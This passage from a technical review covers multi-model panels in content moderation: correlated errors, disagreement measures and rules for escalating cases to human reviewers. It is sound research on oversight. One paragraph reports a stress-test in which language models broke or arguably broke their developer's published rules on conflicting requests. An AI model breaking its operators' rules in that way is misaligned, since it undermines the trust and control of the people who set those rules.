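The GPQA result rests on only 26 of the 198 questions, those on which the panel was unanimous. Six of its answers were graded wrong, giving an accuracy of 76.9%. Liu read all six and found that two were right but the grading software had failed to match their wording. Counting those two as right raises the accuracy to 85%. In one of the four remaining cases, every model gave an energy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, every model counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle in an accelerator, and the right answer was 3,536. These errors come from shared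 habits of working, so a fifth model with the same habits would probably have agreed too.

The MMLU-Pro results are more worrying than those on GPQA. The panel was unanimous on almost half of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and 143 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Escalating only the questions without a unanimous answer would therefore send about half to reviewers and still let through one wrong answer for every seven questions asked. On GPQA, the same rule would send 87% of questions to reviewers but let few errors through.

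### Studies in which agreement helped little

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that none of five ways of combining models' votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The researchers asked five open models questions with two possible answers, drew 25 answers to each question from each model and pooled the 125 votes. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events that took place after the models' training. On those later events, all five methods did no better than guessing.

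One of the five was a rule designed for crowds in which most people share a mistake. It picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expect others to answer, most say yes and expect others to agree. The few who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. If people predict 92% "yes" on average and only 80% say it, "no" is more popular than predicted, so the rule picks "no". The rule requires a minority that knows the answer and foresees everyone else's mistake. The models apparently had no such minority on the expert questions, where the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time.

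The tests were small, with 35 expert questions and 100 of each of the other kinds. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers screened out questions that leading models could answer, so low scores on them partly reflect that screening.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on questions with no right answer, giving them a string of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa already corrects for a model's overall tendency to pick one letter, so these models must have responded similarly to particular strings. They may simply have copied a letter that appeared in the string, for example, but the result still shows that models can agree without sharing any relevant knowledge.

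Ding's 265,000 answers show that a single model can repeat the same mistake consistently. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model in the main study, reached agreement of 0.8 or more on 77% of its GPQA entries. It was wrong on 48% of those entries, compared with 52% of all its GPQA entries, so high agreement barely separated good answers from bad ones. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of entries in the same comparison and was wrong on 36% of those high-agreement entries.

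Different prompts did not eliminate shared errors. The students who collected the answers wrote their own prompts, and about two or three students ran each question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong answer.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data by simulating, for each question, a model that has a fixed preference among the wrong options and draws each answer independently. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers. So on GPQA, taking more samples mostly measures the model's existing preference more precisely, whether or not that preference is right.

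### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from treating two uses of agreement as one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting makes answers more accurate overall. A deferral design instead needs unanimous answers to be right more often than split ones. Liu's panel met that need even on GPQA, where it got 37% of all questions right and 77% of those it answered unanimously. GPT-4.1's repeated answers did not, since accuracy was only 52% at high agreement, compared with 48% overall.

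Panel composition explains some of that contrast. Ding's main study polled one model at a time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 125 votes, but from only five models, two of them from the GPT-oss family and two from the Qwen family. Liu had four votes, each from a different developer's model.

The strength of agreement as evidence also depends on the task. In maths, agreement on one number is strong evidence because there are so many possible wrong answers. On a two-option question, all the agents that are wrong give the same answer. More options don't necessarily prevent this. MMLU-Pro has up to ten, but its floor was the highest in Liu's tests because many wrong agents picked the same tempting option.

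Models are more likely to all fail on a question when they answer in free form, but when they do, they are less likely to give the same wrong answer. When Chen asked GPQA questions in free-response form, all the models failed on 12.7% of them, more than in multiple choice, where a model can pick the right letter by luck. Liu's GPQA panel seems to have answered in free form too, judging by answers such as "1900 kJ/mol". That would help explain why the panel was so rarely unanimous and scored only 37%.

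The age of the models matters too. GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. When Ding's students told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, the error rate of its high-agreement answers on GPQA fell from 39% to 28%. Newer models still reach high agreement on wrong answers. In Ding's small check of Claude models, Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Ding suspects a few GPQA answer keys are faulty, however.

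Nobody has run the same panel on all these tasks, so we can't say how much each cause contributes to the difference. Taken together, the results broadly show that agreement is good evidence on maths problems when the agents come from different developers, but weak evidence on two-option questions or when all the votes come from one model.

### Do more accurate models share more errors?

Better agents make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. In one collection of 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

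Pairs of models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or a base architecture, and when both were more accurate. In the 71-model collection, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while a shared developer went with about 2 points more. In a collection of 349 open models, a shared developer mattered more than accuracy.

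Faulty answer keys may account for some of this overlap. A very accurate model gets few ordinary questions wrong, so questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of its apparent errors, and another accurate model will be marked wrong on the same ones. Even so, a builder can't assume that stronger models from different companies make independent errors.

Studies from 2026 often express the overlap in errors as a number of effective votes, calculated as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for N agents with an average error correlation of ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models with a ρ of 0.39 had 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data for online shops, and they had about 2.6 effective votes. Adding agents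 can't raise the number above 1/ρ, so a panel with ρ = 0.4 stays below 2.5. Effective votes measure redundancy, and a low number doesn't mean that the panel performs like two or three of its agents. The SynthAVE panel was more accurate than any of its members.

The most extreme result comes from live stock-market advice. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When the market was calm and each model said either "buy" or "sell", all three said "buy" 97% of the time. The error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time.

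These models came from three companies on two continents and had no access to each other's answers, but they all tended to recommend buying. When agents nearly always give the same answer, their errors will nearly always coincide, whatever information each one has. The figures exclude days on which any of the three recommended holding, so they probably overstate the agreement. The equivalent for a moderation panel would be five agents that remove almost everything, which an operator can spot from the votes alone.

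### Choosing the agents

A builder might take all this as a reason to look for the most diverse agents. Accuracy usually matters more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two agents with error rates p₁ and p₂ on yes-or-no questions:

Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two agents are each wrong on 10% of cases and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of cases. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers that to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each agent's error rate to 7% lowers it to 2.8%.

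One experiment used simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

Weak agents can also make a vote less accurate. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested majority voting in groups of three models on three tests. In every group, at least one other model correctly answered questions that the best model got wrong, so combining their answers could have improved accuracy. But the vote beat the best model in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of groups on the three tests.

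Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, tested seven models whose accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%. When each model had one vote, the group's accuracy was 88.6%, well below the best model's 95.3%. Weighting the votes by each model's record on labelled questions raised the group's accuracy to 96.2%. Each weight was the logarithm of the model's odds of being right. Based on overall accuracy, the best model's vote counted more than five times as much as the weakest model's. Liu found that weighting by accuracy made almost no difference for a panel that already beat single-model voting. Weighting helps mainly when the agents differ greatly in accuracy, and in that case the best agent alone may do nearly as well.

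**Different developers.** Among agents of similar accuracy, different families are the better choice, and the benefit varies a lot by task.

| Source | Task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Maths and science | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen | Mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SynthAVE | Product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

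A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

*SynthAVE* found that changing the prompt adds less than changing the model family. The five moderation agents share one model, so although different briefs may produce useful arguments about values, if the model fails to recognize a new slur, that failure will affect all five. Replacing two of them with models from other developers would be an easy improvement.

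On multiple-choice questions, a builder can also shuffle the options for each agent. When Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, shuffling cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the position of the options had been influencing its answers. The sample was small, and the problem seems to be worse for some models than others. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a shared preference for certain answer letters across 24 models, but this preference came largely from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

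Agents that see different evidence are more likely to err independently. In content moderation, for example, one agent could read the thread, another the account's history, and a third recent reports about new slang. However, most of the agents may then vote without seeing the fact that decides the case.

In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026), three agents answered questions from separate pieces of evidence, and another model wrote the final answer after seeing only their answers. Its accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower than when it answered from the evidence itself. Giving it the evidence along with the answers recovered nearly all of the loss on one set of questions and just over a third on another. The model or reviewer making the final decision should therefore receive the agents' evidence as well as their answers.

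In a separate test, the original agents lowered the final model's accuracy to 41.5%, from 46.5% when it answered without any agents. When Kim replaced them with stronger agents that also had more room to reason, accuracy rose to 62.0%.

**No communication before voting.** A builder who wants to use agreement as evidence should count the votes agents cast before any discussion. This prevents agents from spreading errors through discussion, but it can't remove errors they already share, as the stock-market calls showed.

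**Adding agents improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others.** Liu found that going from two models to six raised accuracy from 41% to 73% on the 30 problems of one maths competition, but only from 96% to 99% on school maths. To save money, Liu ran two models first and called the other two only if they disagreed. On MATH-500 this matched the four-model vote while using 2.2 calls per question instead of four. Stopping at two agents is riskier in a deferral design that accepts whatever they agree on. With a = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, the floor is 4.3% for two agents and 1.9% for three.

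### Estimating error correlation from labelled cases

Published error correlations are only a starting point, because they change with the task and the models. An operator needs a sample of cases with known right answers to measure the correlations in its own panel. The sample must include randomly chosen unanimous cases, since reviewers' decisions on escalated cases don't show whether the agents were right on the cases that never reached a reviewer.

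The correct answers should come from people or from a later outcome, not from another model, which may share the agents' errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models because it marks an answer as right when it makes the same mistake.

Suppose the operator labels 400 cases. Agent A is wrong on 80, agent B on 60, and both on 36. The error rates are 0.20 and 0.15, and the rate of joint error is 0.09. Independence would give 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 12 cases. The error correlation is the excess divided by the largest scale on which the two error rates can vary together:

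ρ = (0.09 − 0.03) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.42

The operator repeats this for every pair and takes the average. For s, Liu uses the fraction of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer. For a keep-or-remove decision, s is 1, so this step is unnecessary.

A few hundred cases are enough for a usable estimate. With 500 questions, Liu's prediction of the panel's accuracy had a margin of about 1.4 points either way. The pattern of wrong answers carried over fairly well from one test to another, so an operator with few labeled cases can use the pattern from another test, but still has to estimate a and ρ from their own cases.

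The operator should also count shared errors directly, because pairwise correlations can miss them. If the whole panel gives the same wrong answer on eight of the 400 cases, the estimated error floor is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 3.9%. Even if the operator finds no shared errors in 300 cases, the floor could still be 1%. A 1% floor may be acceptable for spam, but at a million posts a day it could mean 10,000 unanimous mistakes a day.

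Treating several answers to one case as separate observations makes the estimate look too precise. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) deals with this for repeated answers from one model by resampling whole questions, with all their answers attached, 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 correlations shows how uncertain the estimate is. The same method works for a panel of agents. Calculating the correlation separately for each language or type of case is also useful, because an average can hide a group in which the agents nearly always fail together.

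Some shared errors are detectable without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. A moderation system could run this check by asking in one call whether a post breaks a rule and in another whether it complies.

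This gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, not an estimate. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The check finds only those six. In the other four, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct answer. In the experiments, after correction for a tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It works least well on models that seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

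## Measuring disagreement and telling its kinds apart

An operator cannot detect a mistake from the agents' votes if all the agents make it. When the agents disagree, the operator can measure how much, but also has to work out why, because the cause determines whether a reviewer can help.

The simplest measure is the vote share, which is 0.6 for a 3–2 split and 0.8 for a 4–1 split. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If a fraction p of the panel gives an answer, that answer contributes −p log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum over all the answers. For a 3–2 split:

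H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97 bits

For a 4–1 split, the same sum is 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.72 bits. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 bit for an even split between two answers. Gini impurity is a similar measure, which for two answers equals 2p(1−p) and runs from 0 to 0.5.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by log₂ n, where n is the number of models, so that it reaches 1 only when every model gives a different answer.

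| Split | Vote share | Entropy (bits) | Entropy ÷ log₂ 5 | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Five agents with two possible answers can't score above 0.42 on the rescaled version, so a threshold of 0.5 would never escalate anything. Otherwise the choice of measure hardly matters here, because all the measures rank the three possible splits in the same order.

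The choice of measure matters more when there are more than two possible answers. If three agents vote to keep a post and two to remove it, the vote share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97. If three vote to keep it, one to remove it and one to put a warning label on it, the vote share is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.37. Yet the second panel is arguably less divided, since a label is a compromise. Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so the standard deviation is better for graded answers. Three agents that score a post's harm at 2, 3 and 4 have the same entropy as three that score it at 0, 3 and 6, but the standard deviations are 0.8 and 2.4.

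### Comparing free text and written reasons

Agents that answer in their own words rarely produce identical text, so the system has to group the answers by meaning before it counts them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) describes a common method called semantic entropy. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same cluster. The system then calculates the entropy over the clusters.

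Suppose five agents name the capital of Australia as "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Counting exact wordings gives five different answers and an entropy of 2.32 bits, while counting meanings gives a 3–1–1 split and 1.37 bits. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each implies the other. "The post attacks refugees" implies "the post attacks a group of people", but not the reverse, and a moderation policy may treat the two differently.

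A system can also compare the reasons agents give for their answers. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, and for two vectors at right angles it is 0. With five agents, the system averages the similarities of all ten pairs.

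*Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the reasons were in 9,746 pairs of answers from AI agents labelling pieces of maths tutoring sessions. The similarity averaged 0.957 when two agents chose the same label and 0.904 when they chose different ones. The averages differ clearly, but both are high, so a score of 0.9 doesn't by itself show that two reasons are similar, and a threshold that works with one embedding model can't be reused with another.

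Embeddings also capture topic and wording better than logic. "The post names a protected group" and "the post names no protected group" can have very similar embeddings, although they contradict each other on a matter of fact.

### Why votes don't reveal the cause

A 3–2 split over the post about "these people" could have at least four causes. The agents may not see the rest of the thread, so some guess that the post is about refugees and others don't. The policy may ban attacks on protected groups without saying whether refugees are one. The split may be random, so another run could give 4–1. Or the agents may agree on what the post and the policy mean but weigh harm against free expression differently.

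All four produce an entropy of 0.97 bits, but each needs a different remedy: fetching the thread, rewriting the rule, running the panel again, or asking someone with the authority to choose between the values.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distribution of a system's answers can't show whether the system lacks knowledge or the question has several acceptable answers. The paper defines the system's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of acceptable answers, p*, and the distribution the system gives, p. This is the sum of p* log(p*/p) over the answers.

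Suppose a panel splits 60–40 between "keep" and "remove". If the acceptable answers also split 60–40, the error is zero. If "remove" is the only right answer, the error is log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits, even though the votes are identical. The general proof works the same way. With K possible answers, the least popular one gets at most 1/K of the votes, so if that one is right, the error is at least log K. No formula applied to the votes, whether vote share, entropy or Gini impurity, can avoid this error.

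Asking each agent repeatedly can at least separate random variation from stable disagreement. Suppose the system asks each of the five agents ten times. In one case, three agents always say "keep" and two always say "remove". In another, every agent says "keep" six times out of ten. The panel's overall entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases, but the average entropy of the individual agents is 0 in the first and 0.97 in the second. Subtracting that average from the panel's entropy leaves 0.97 bits of stable disagreement in the first case and none in the second. This takes 50 calls instead of five, and it still doesn't show whether a stable split comes from facts, rules or values.

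The problem also shows up in experiments. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how well various scores detect ambiguous questions, such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are reasonable answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen ambiguous question above a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. With an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores based on the spread of answers reached only about 0.54 on one set of questions. Scores based on the model's internal activations reached 0.73, but operators who use a commercial model through its public interface usually can't see those activations.

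Missing information doesn't always cause disagreement, either. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from 539 questions. The three models they tested rarely asked for clarification, and mostly picked one reading and answered confidently. Similarly, if all five moderation agents guess that "these people" are politicians, they will vote 5–0 even though none of them has seen the thread.

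### Four states and their default actions

Wawer and Chudziak try to recover some of the lost information by looking at the reasons as well as the votes. Their scheme puts each case into one of four states:

- In convergent agreement, the agents reach the same conclusion for similar reasons. The system accepts it.
- In divergent agreement, they reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The system accepts the conclusion and keeps the different reasons, since people affected by the decision may need different explanations.
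- In divergent disagreement, both the conclusions and the reasons differ. The system seeks more context, because the agents may have interpreted the post differently.
- In convergent disagreement, the agents give similar reasons but reach different conclusions. The system escalates the case, on the theory that the agents understand it alike and weigh the values differently.

In their experiments, the agents counted as agreeing if at least four of the five matched, and their reasons counted as similar if the average similarity was at least 0.72. The post about "these people" had a 3–2 vote and a similarity of 0.78, so it counts as convergent disagreement and goes to a reviewer.

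These actions are defaults. A case that is high-risk or subject to a legal requirement goes to a person whatever its state. If a case is low-risk and escalation is expensive, Wawer and Chudziak let the system accept the leading answer and keep the reasons. They don't say which override takes precedence when a low-risk case is also subject to a legal requirement. The legal requirement should, and operators should put that rule in writing.

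The system also needs a way to judge risk that doesn't depend on the agents' votes. If all five agents miss a coded threat, they may rate the post as low-risk too.

### The test on 1,000 posts

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak tested the scheme on their 1,000 hate-speech posts, which come with each human annotator's rating. The five agents all ran on GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, with different prompts. For each post, they measured human disagreement as the spread of the annotators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The task was to pick out the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement.

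The four-state scheme had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy and 0.68 for dissimilarity of reasons without the votes. A classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement had 0.73, so the scheme did about as well without that training data. With only 250 posts in the top quarter, each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.04. The scheme's lead over vote entropy is probably real but not large.

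| State | Default action | Posts | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Accept, keep reasons | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent agreement | Accept | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent disagreement | Seek context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | Escalate | 127 | 0.81 |

Most of the information about human disagreement is in the agents' votes rather than their reasons. Human disagreement averaged 0.38 on posts where the agents agreed and 0.74 on posts where they didn't. Among the posts that split the agents, it was only 0.08 higher when their reasons were similar than when they differed. In the earlier test on 600 posts, the difference between the similar-reasons and different-reasons cases was not statistically significant. Yet the scheme relies on this distinction to decide whether a post goes to a person or back to the machine for more context.

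The ranking held up when Wawer and Chudziak repeated the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, but not when they gave all five agents the same prompt. In that case, the scheme did slightly worse than dissimilarity of reasons alone.

This rules out random variation between runs as the source of the gain. It also shows how much the result depends on whoever writes the prompts. The agents disagree about posts that get different treatment under harm prevention and free expression because someone chose those two briefs. Dropping the harm-prevention agent halved the scheme's advantage, so an operator who leaves out a point of view will miss some of the conflicts it would have revealed.

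### How many posts reach a reviewer

Under the default rules, the system accepts 238 of the 1,000 posts, seeks context for 635 and escalates 127. An earlier version would have sent 762 posts to reviewers because it escalated both disagreement states. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities. They found that human moderators disagreed on about one case in seven, in a set of cases that had not been selected for being contested.

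Neither version finds the most contested posts well. Escalating only convergent disagreement gives reviewers 127 posts, so they miss at least 123 of the 250 in the top quarter. Escalating both states catches more of those 250, but at least two thirds of the posts reviewers see come from outside the top quarter.

Wawer and Chudziak also report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are contested with the share of contested posts that the system flags. The scheme scored 0.59, compared with 0.50 for vote entropy. A rule that flagged all 762 posts couldn't score above 0.49, so the rule that scored 0.59 must have flagged fewer. The operator has to choose between flagging every post and flagging only some, based on how serious a missed case is and how much time reviewers have.

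Much depends on how the system handles the 635 posts that need context, which nobody has tested. The scheme lets the system either look for information or hold another round of discussion. Looking for information is the better choice because agents in a debate often go along with the majority. For the post about "these people", the system could fetch the thread and run the panel again from scratch. If the agents are still split, it makes sense to escalate the post rather than keep searching.

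### Do the four states mean what they seem to?

The interpretation of convergent disagreement assumes that the agents' written reasons reflect how they decided. But as Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge, a language model can produce a plausible justification for a conclusion it reached some other way. People do this too, which is one reason that asking annotators to explain their decisions isn't a full solution.

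The reasons may also reflect the prompts more than the post. A legal agent will write about incitement and protected classes whatever it reads. Among the 1,000 posts, the agents gave similar reasons in 17% of the cases where they agreed and 17% of the cases where they disagreed, so similarity had almost nothing to do with agreement. Similarity did track agreement in a study by Tajik and colleagues, whose agents had different personalities but followed the same set of definitions. Those agents gave similar reasons in about two thirds of the pairs with matching labels and a tenth of the others. Different briefs probably make the reasons look different even when the agents interpret a post the same way. If so, many of the 635 posts in divergent disagreement don't lack context.

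The example post shows the opposite problem. It counts as convergent disagreement, which is supposed to mean that the agents share an understanding of the case. But the harm-prevention agent treated "these people" as an out-group under attack, while the context agent saw no identifiable group. They disagreed at least partly about whom the post refers to, and the thread might settle that.

The scheme's handling of convergent agreement is even harder to defend. It treats this as the easiest state and accepts those posts without keeping the reasons, but people disagreed far more about them (0.59) than about posts where the agents agreed for different reasons (0.34). Only 41 posts showed convergent agreement, but the same pattern appeared in both analyses of the earlier sample of 600.

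One possible explanation is that obvious posts are easy under every brief, so each agent settles them in its own terms, while a borderline post may draw all five agents to the same ambiguous phrase. This is only a guess, but the evidence doesn't justify accepting these posts automatically in any case. They made up 4% of the sample, so sending them to reviewers would add little work. Divergent agreement is a much better candidate for automatic acceptance.

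The test results also seem to conflict. Human disagreement averaged 0.76 for posts with similar reasons and 0.64 for posts with dissimilar reasons, but the same test found that dissimilarity predicts human disagreement. Both can be true if the relationship isn't a straight line, for example if the posts with the least similar reasons are very contested. An operator should check whether similar reasons go with more or less human disagreement in its own cases before giving the similarity score much weight.

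In this sample too, annotators can disagree because they lack context or rate carelessly. So even a perfect score on the test wouldn't show that the system had found conflicts of values, or that a reviewer would decide those posts better than the panel.

### Models tend to disagree where people do

The evidence is better for the broader claim that disagreement among models is a sign of disagreement among people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, the three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts using the same instructions.

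In the seven studies where the humans agreed most reliably, the models' average Gini impurity was 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. These tasks cover subjects from taxes to moral rhetoric, so the pattern isn't specific to hate speech.

The models still mostly agreed on the texts that divided people. With 13 models, an 11–2 split has a Gini impurity of 0.26, so an impurity of 0.25 means about 85% agreement. A system that escalates only when agreement falls below 80% would probably let many of these texts through. Disagreement among models is useful for deciding what to look at first, but agreement among them is poor evidence that people would agree.

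Nakamura and colleagues see ambiguity in the texts or instructions as the common cause. But a text could also have one right answer that both people and models often miss. The researchers' strongest evidence for ambiguity comes from one task, judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. After they rewrote the instructions, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans were the researchers themselves, so working on the new instructions may have helped them agree. But most of the recent models also came closer to the humans' labels. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

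Some other signs of a hard case don't require a panel. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that models write longer reasoning on the moderation decisions that people find difficult. Agents can also be allowed to say they're unsure. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), the models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" on the same kinds of question that made human annotators hesitate. In most mismatches, the model declined to commit where a person had picked a side, which is a much milder problem than choosing the opposite side.

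The meaning of a disagreement depends on which models are compared. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found large inconsistencies in how the systems handled the same hate speech. Models from different developers share fewer errors, but some of their disagreements will reflect the companies' different standards rather than anything contested about the post.

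Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, also found that disagreement within a group of similar models shrinks predictably as the models grow, and that errors caused by the whole family's limits never show up as disagreement. They studied groups of trained models rather than prompted agents, but an operator that upgrades its panel to larger models should still expect fewer splits and recheck its threshold.

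### Separating facts, rules and values

One set of votes can't show why agents disagree, so the most direct test is to change something and see whether the split goes away. The operator can rerun the panel unchanged to check for random variation, then add the missing thread, then replace a vague rule with a narrower one. If the agents agree after reading the thread, they probably lacked a fact. If they agree once the policy says that refugees are a protected group, the rule was probably unclear. If they still disagree after all three steps, a conflict of values is a plausible cause, though they may still be missing a fact that nobody thought to supply.

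Doing this for every post would take a lot of work, but patterns across many cases can also reveal unclear rules. He and colleagues calculate a disagreement score for each label by averaging the entropy of the cases where models used it, weighting each case by the number of models that did. Suppose three agents cite a rule on hostile rhetoric in a post with an entropy of 0.97, and five cite it in a unanimous post, which has an entropy of 0. The rule's score is (3 × 0.97 + 5 × 0)/8 = 0.36. High scores show which rules to reread first.

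They used this approach to improve instructions for labelling tutoring sessions. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks, and experts then labelled some of the cases where the models disagreed and explained their decisions. A language model used those explanations to revise the instructions. Models following the new version matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that two experts had spent six months developing. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert labels made them worse than the first draft. The experts' few hours of work achieved more because each explanation could improve how the models labelled many later cases.

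Contradictions within the rules also cause disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on requests written to force a choice between two values. All five broke or arguably broke OpenAI's published rules on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. In those cases, the researchers found principles that conflict. However, three models judged whether the rules were broken, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five tested. The three judges agreed only moderately with each other, partly because they interpreted the rules differently.

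Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, work from annotators' decisions rather than their stated reasons. They describe each text by simple features, such as whether it mentions a weapon, and fit a small set of rules that predicts one annotator's decisions. Comparing the rules for two annotators shows what they treat differently. To test this, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. The method is approximate, and on one dataset its simplest version predicted between 73% and 82% of the decisions of five language models.

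They also applied it to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a reply as unsafe because the user had said something offensive. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy didn't clearly address. Groups of raters also differed. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

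Better training can fix a misunderstood task, and clearer wording can fix some gaps in a policy. But Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Deciding that "protected group" includes refugees would settle both the vote on the post and a political question that the old wording left open. Whoever is responsible for the policy should make that choice, because if a reviewer makes it for one post, the next reviewer can still decide the opposite.

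## Setting the threshold for sending a case to a person

Some cases stay uncertain even after the operator has clarified the rules and fetched the missing context. The operator then has to set the minimum probability of being right that the panel's answer must have before the system acts on it. That minimum depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose a review costs 2 and a wrong decision costs 50, in any unit as long as it's the same for both. If the panel's answer is right with probability p, acting on it costs 50 × (1 − p) on average. Sending the case to a reviewer who is never wrong costs 2. Escalating is cheaper when

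2 < 50 × (1 − p), which means p < 1 − 2/50 = 0.96

Acting on an answer with a 90% chance of being right costs 5 on average, so the case should go to the reviewer. At 98%, the average cost is 1, so the system should act. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises the average cost if the probabilities are calibrated.

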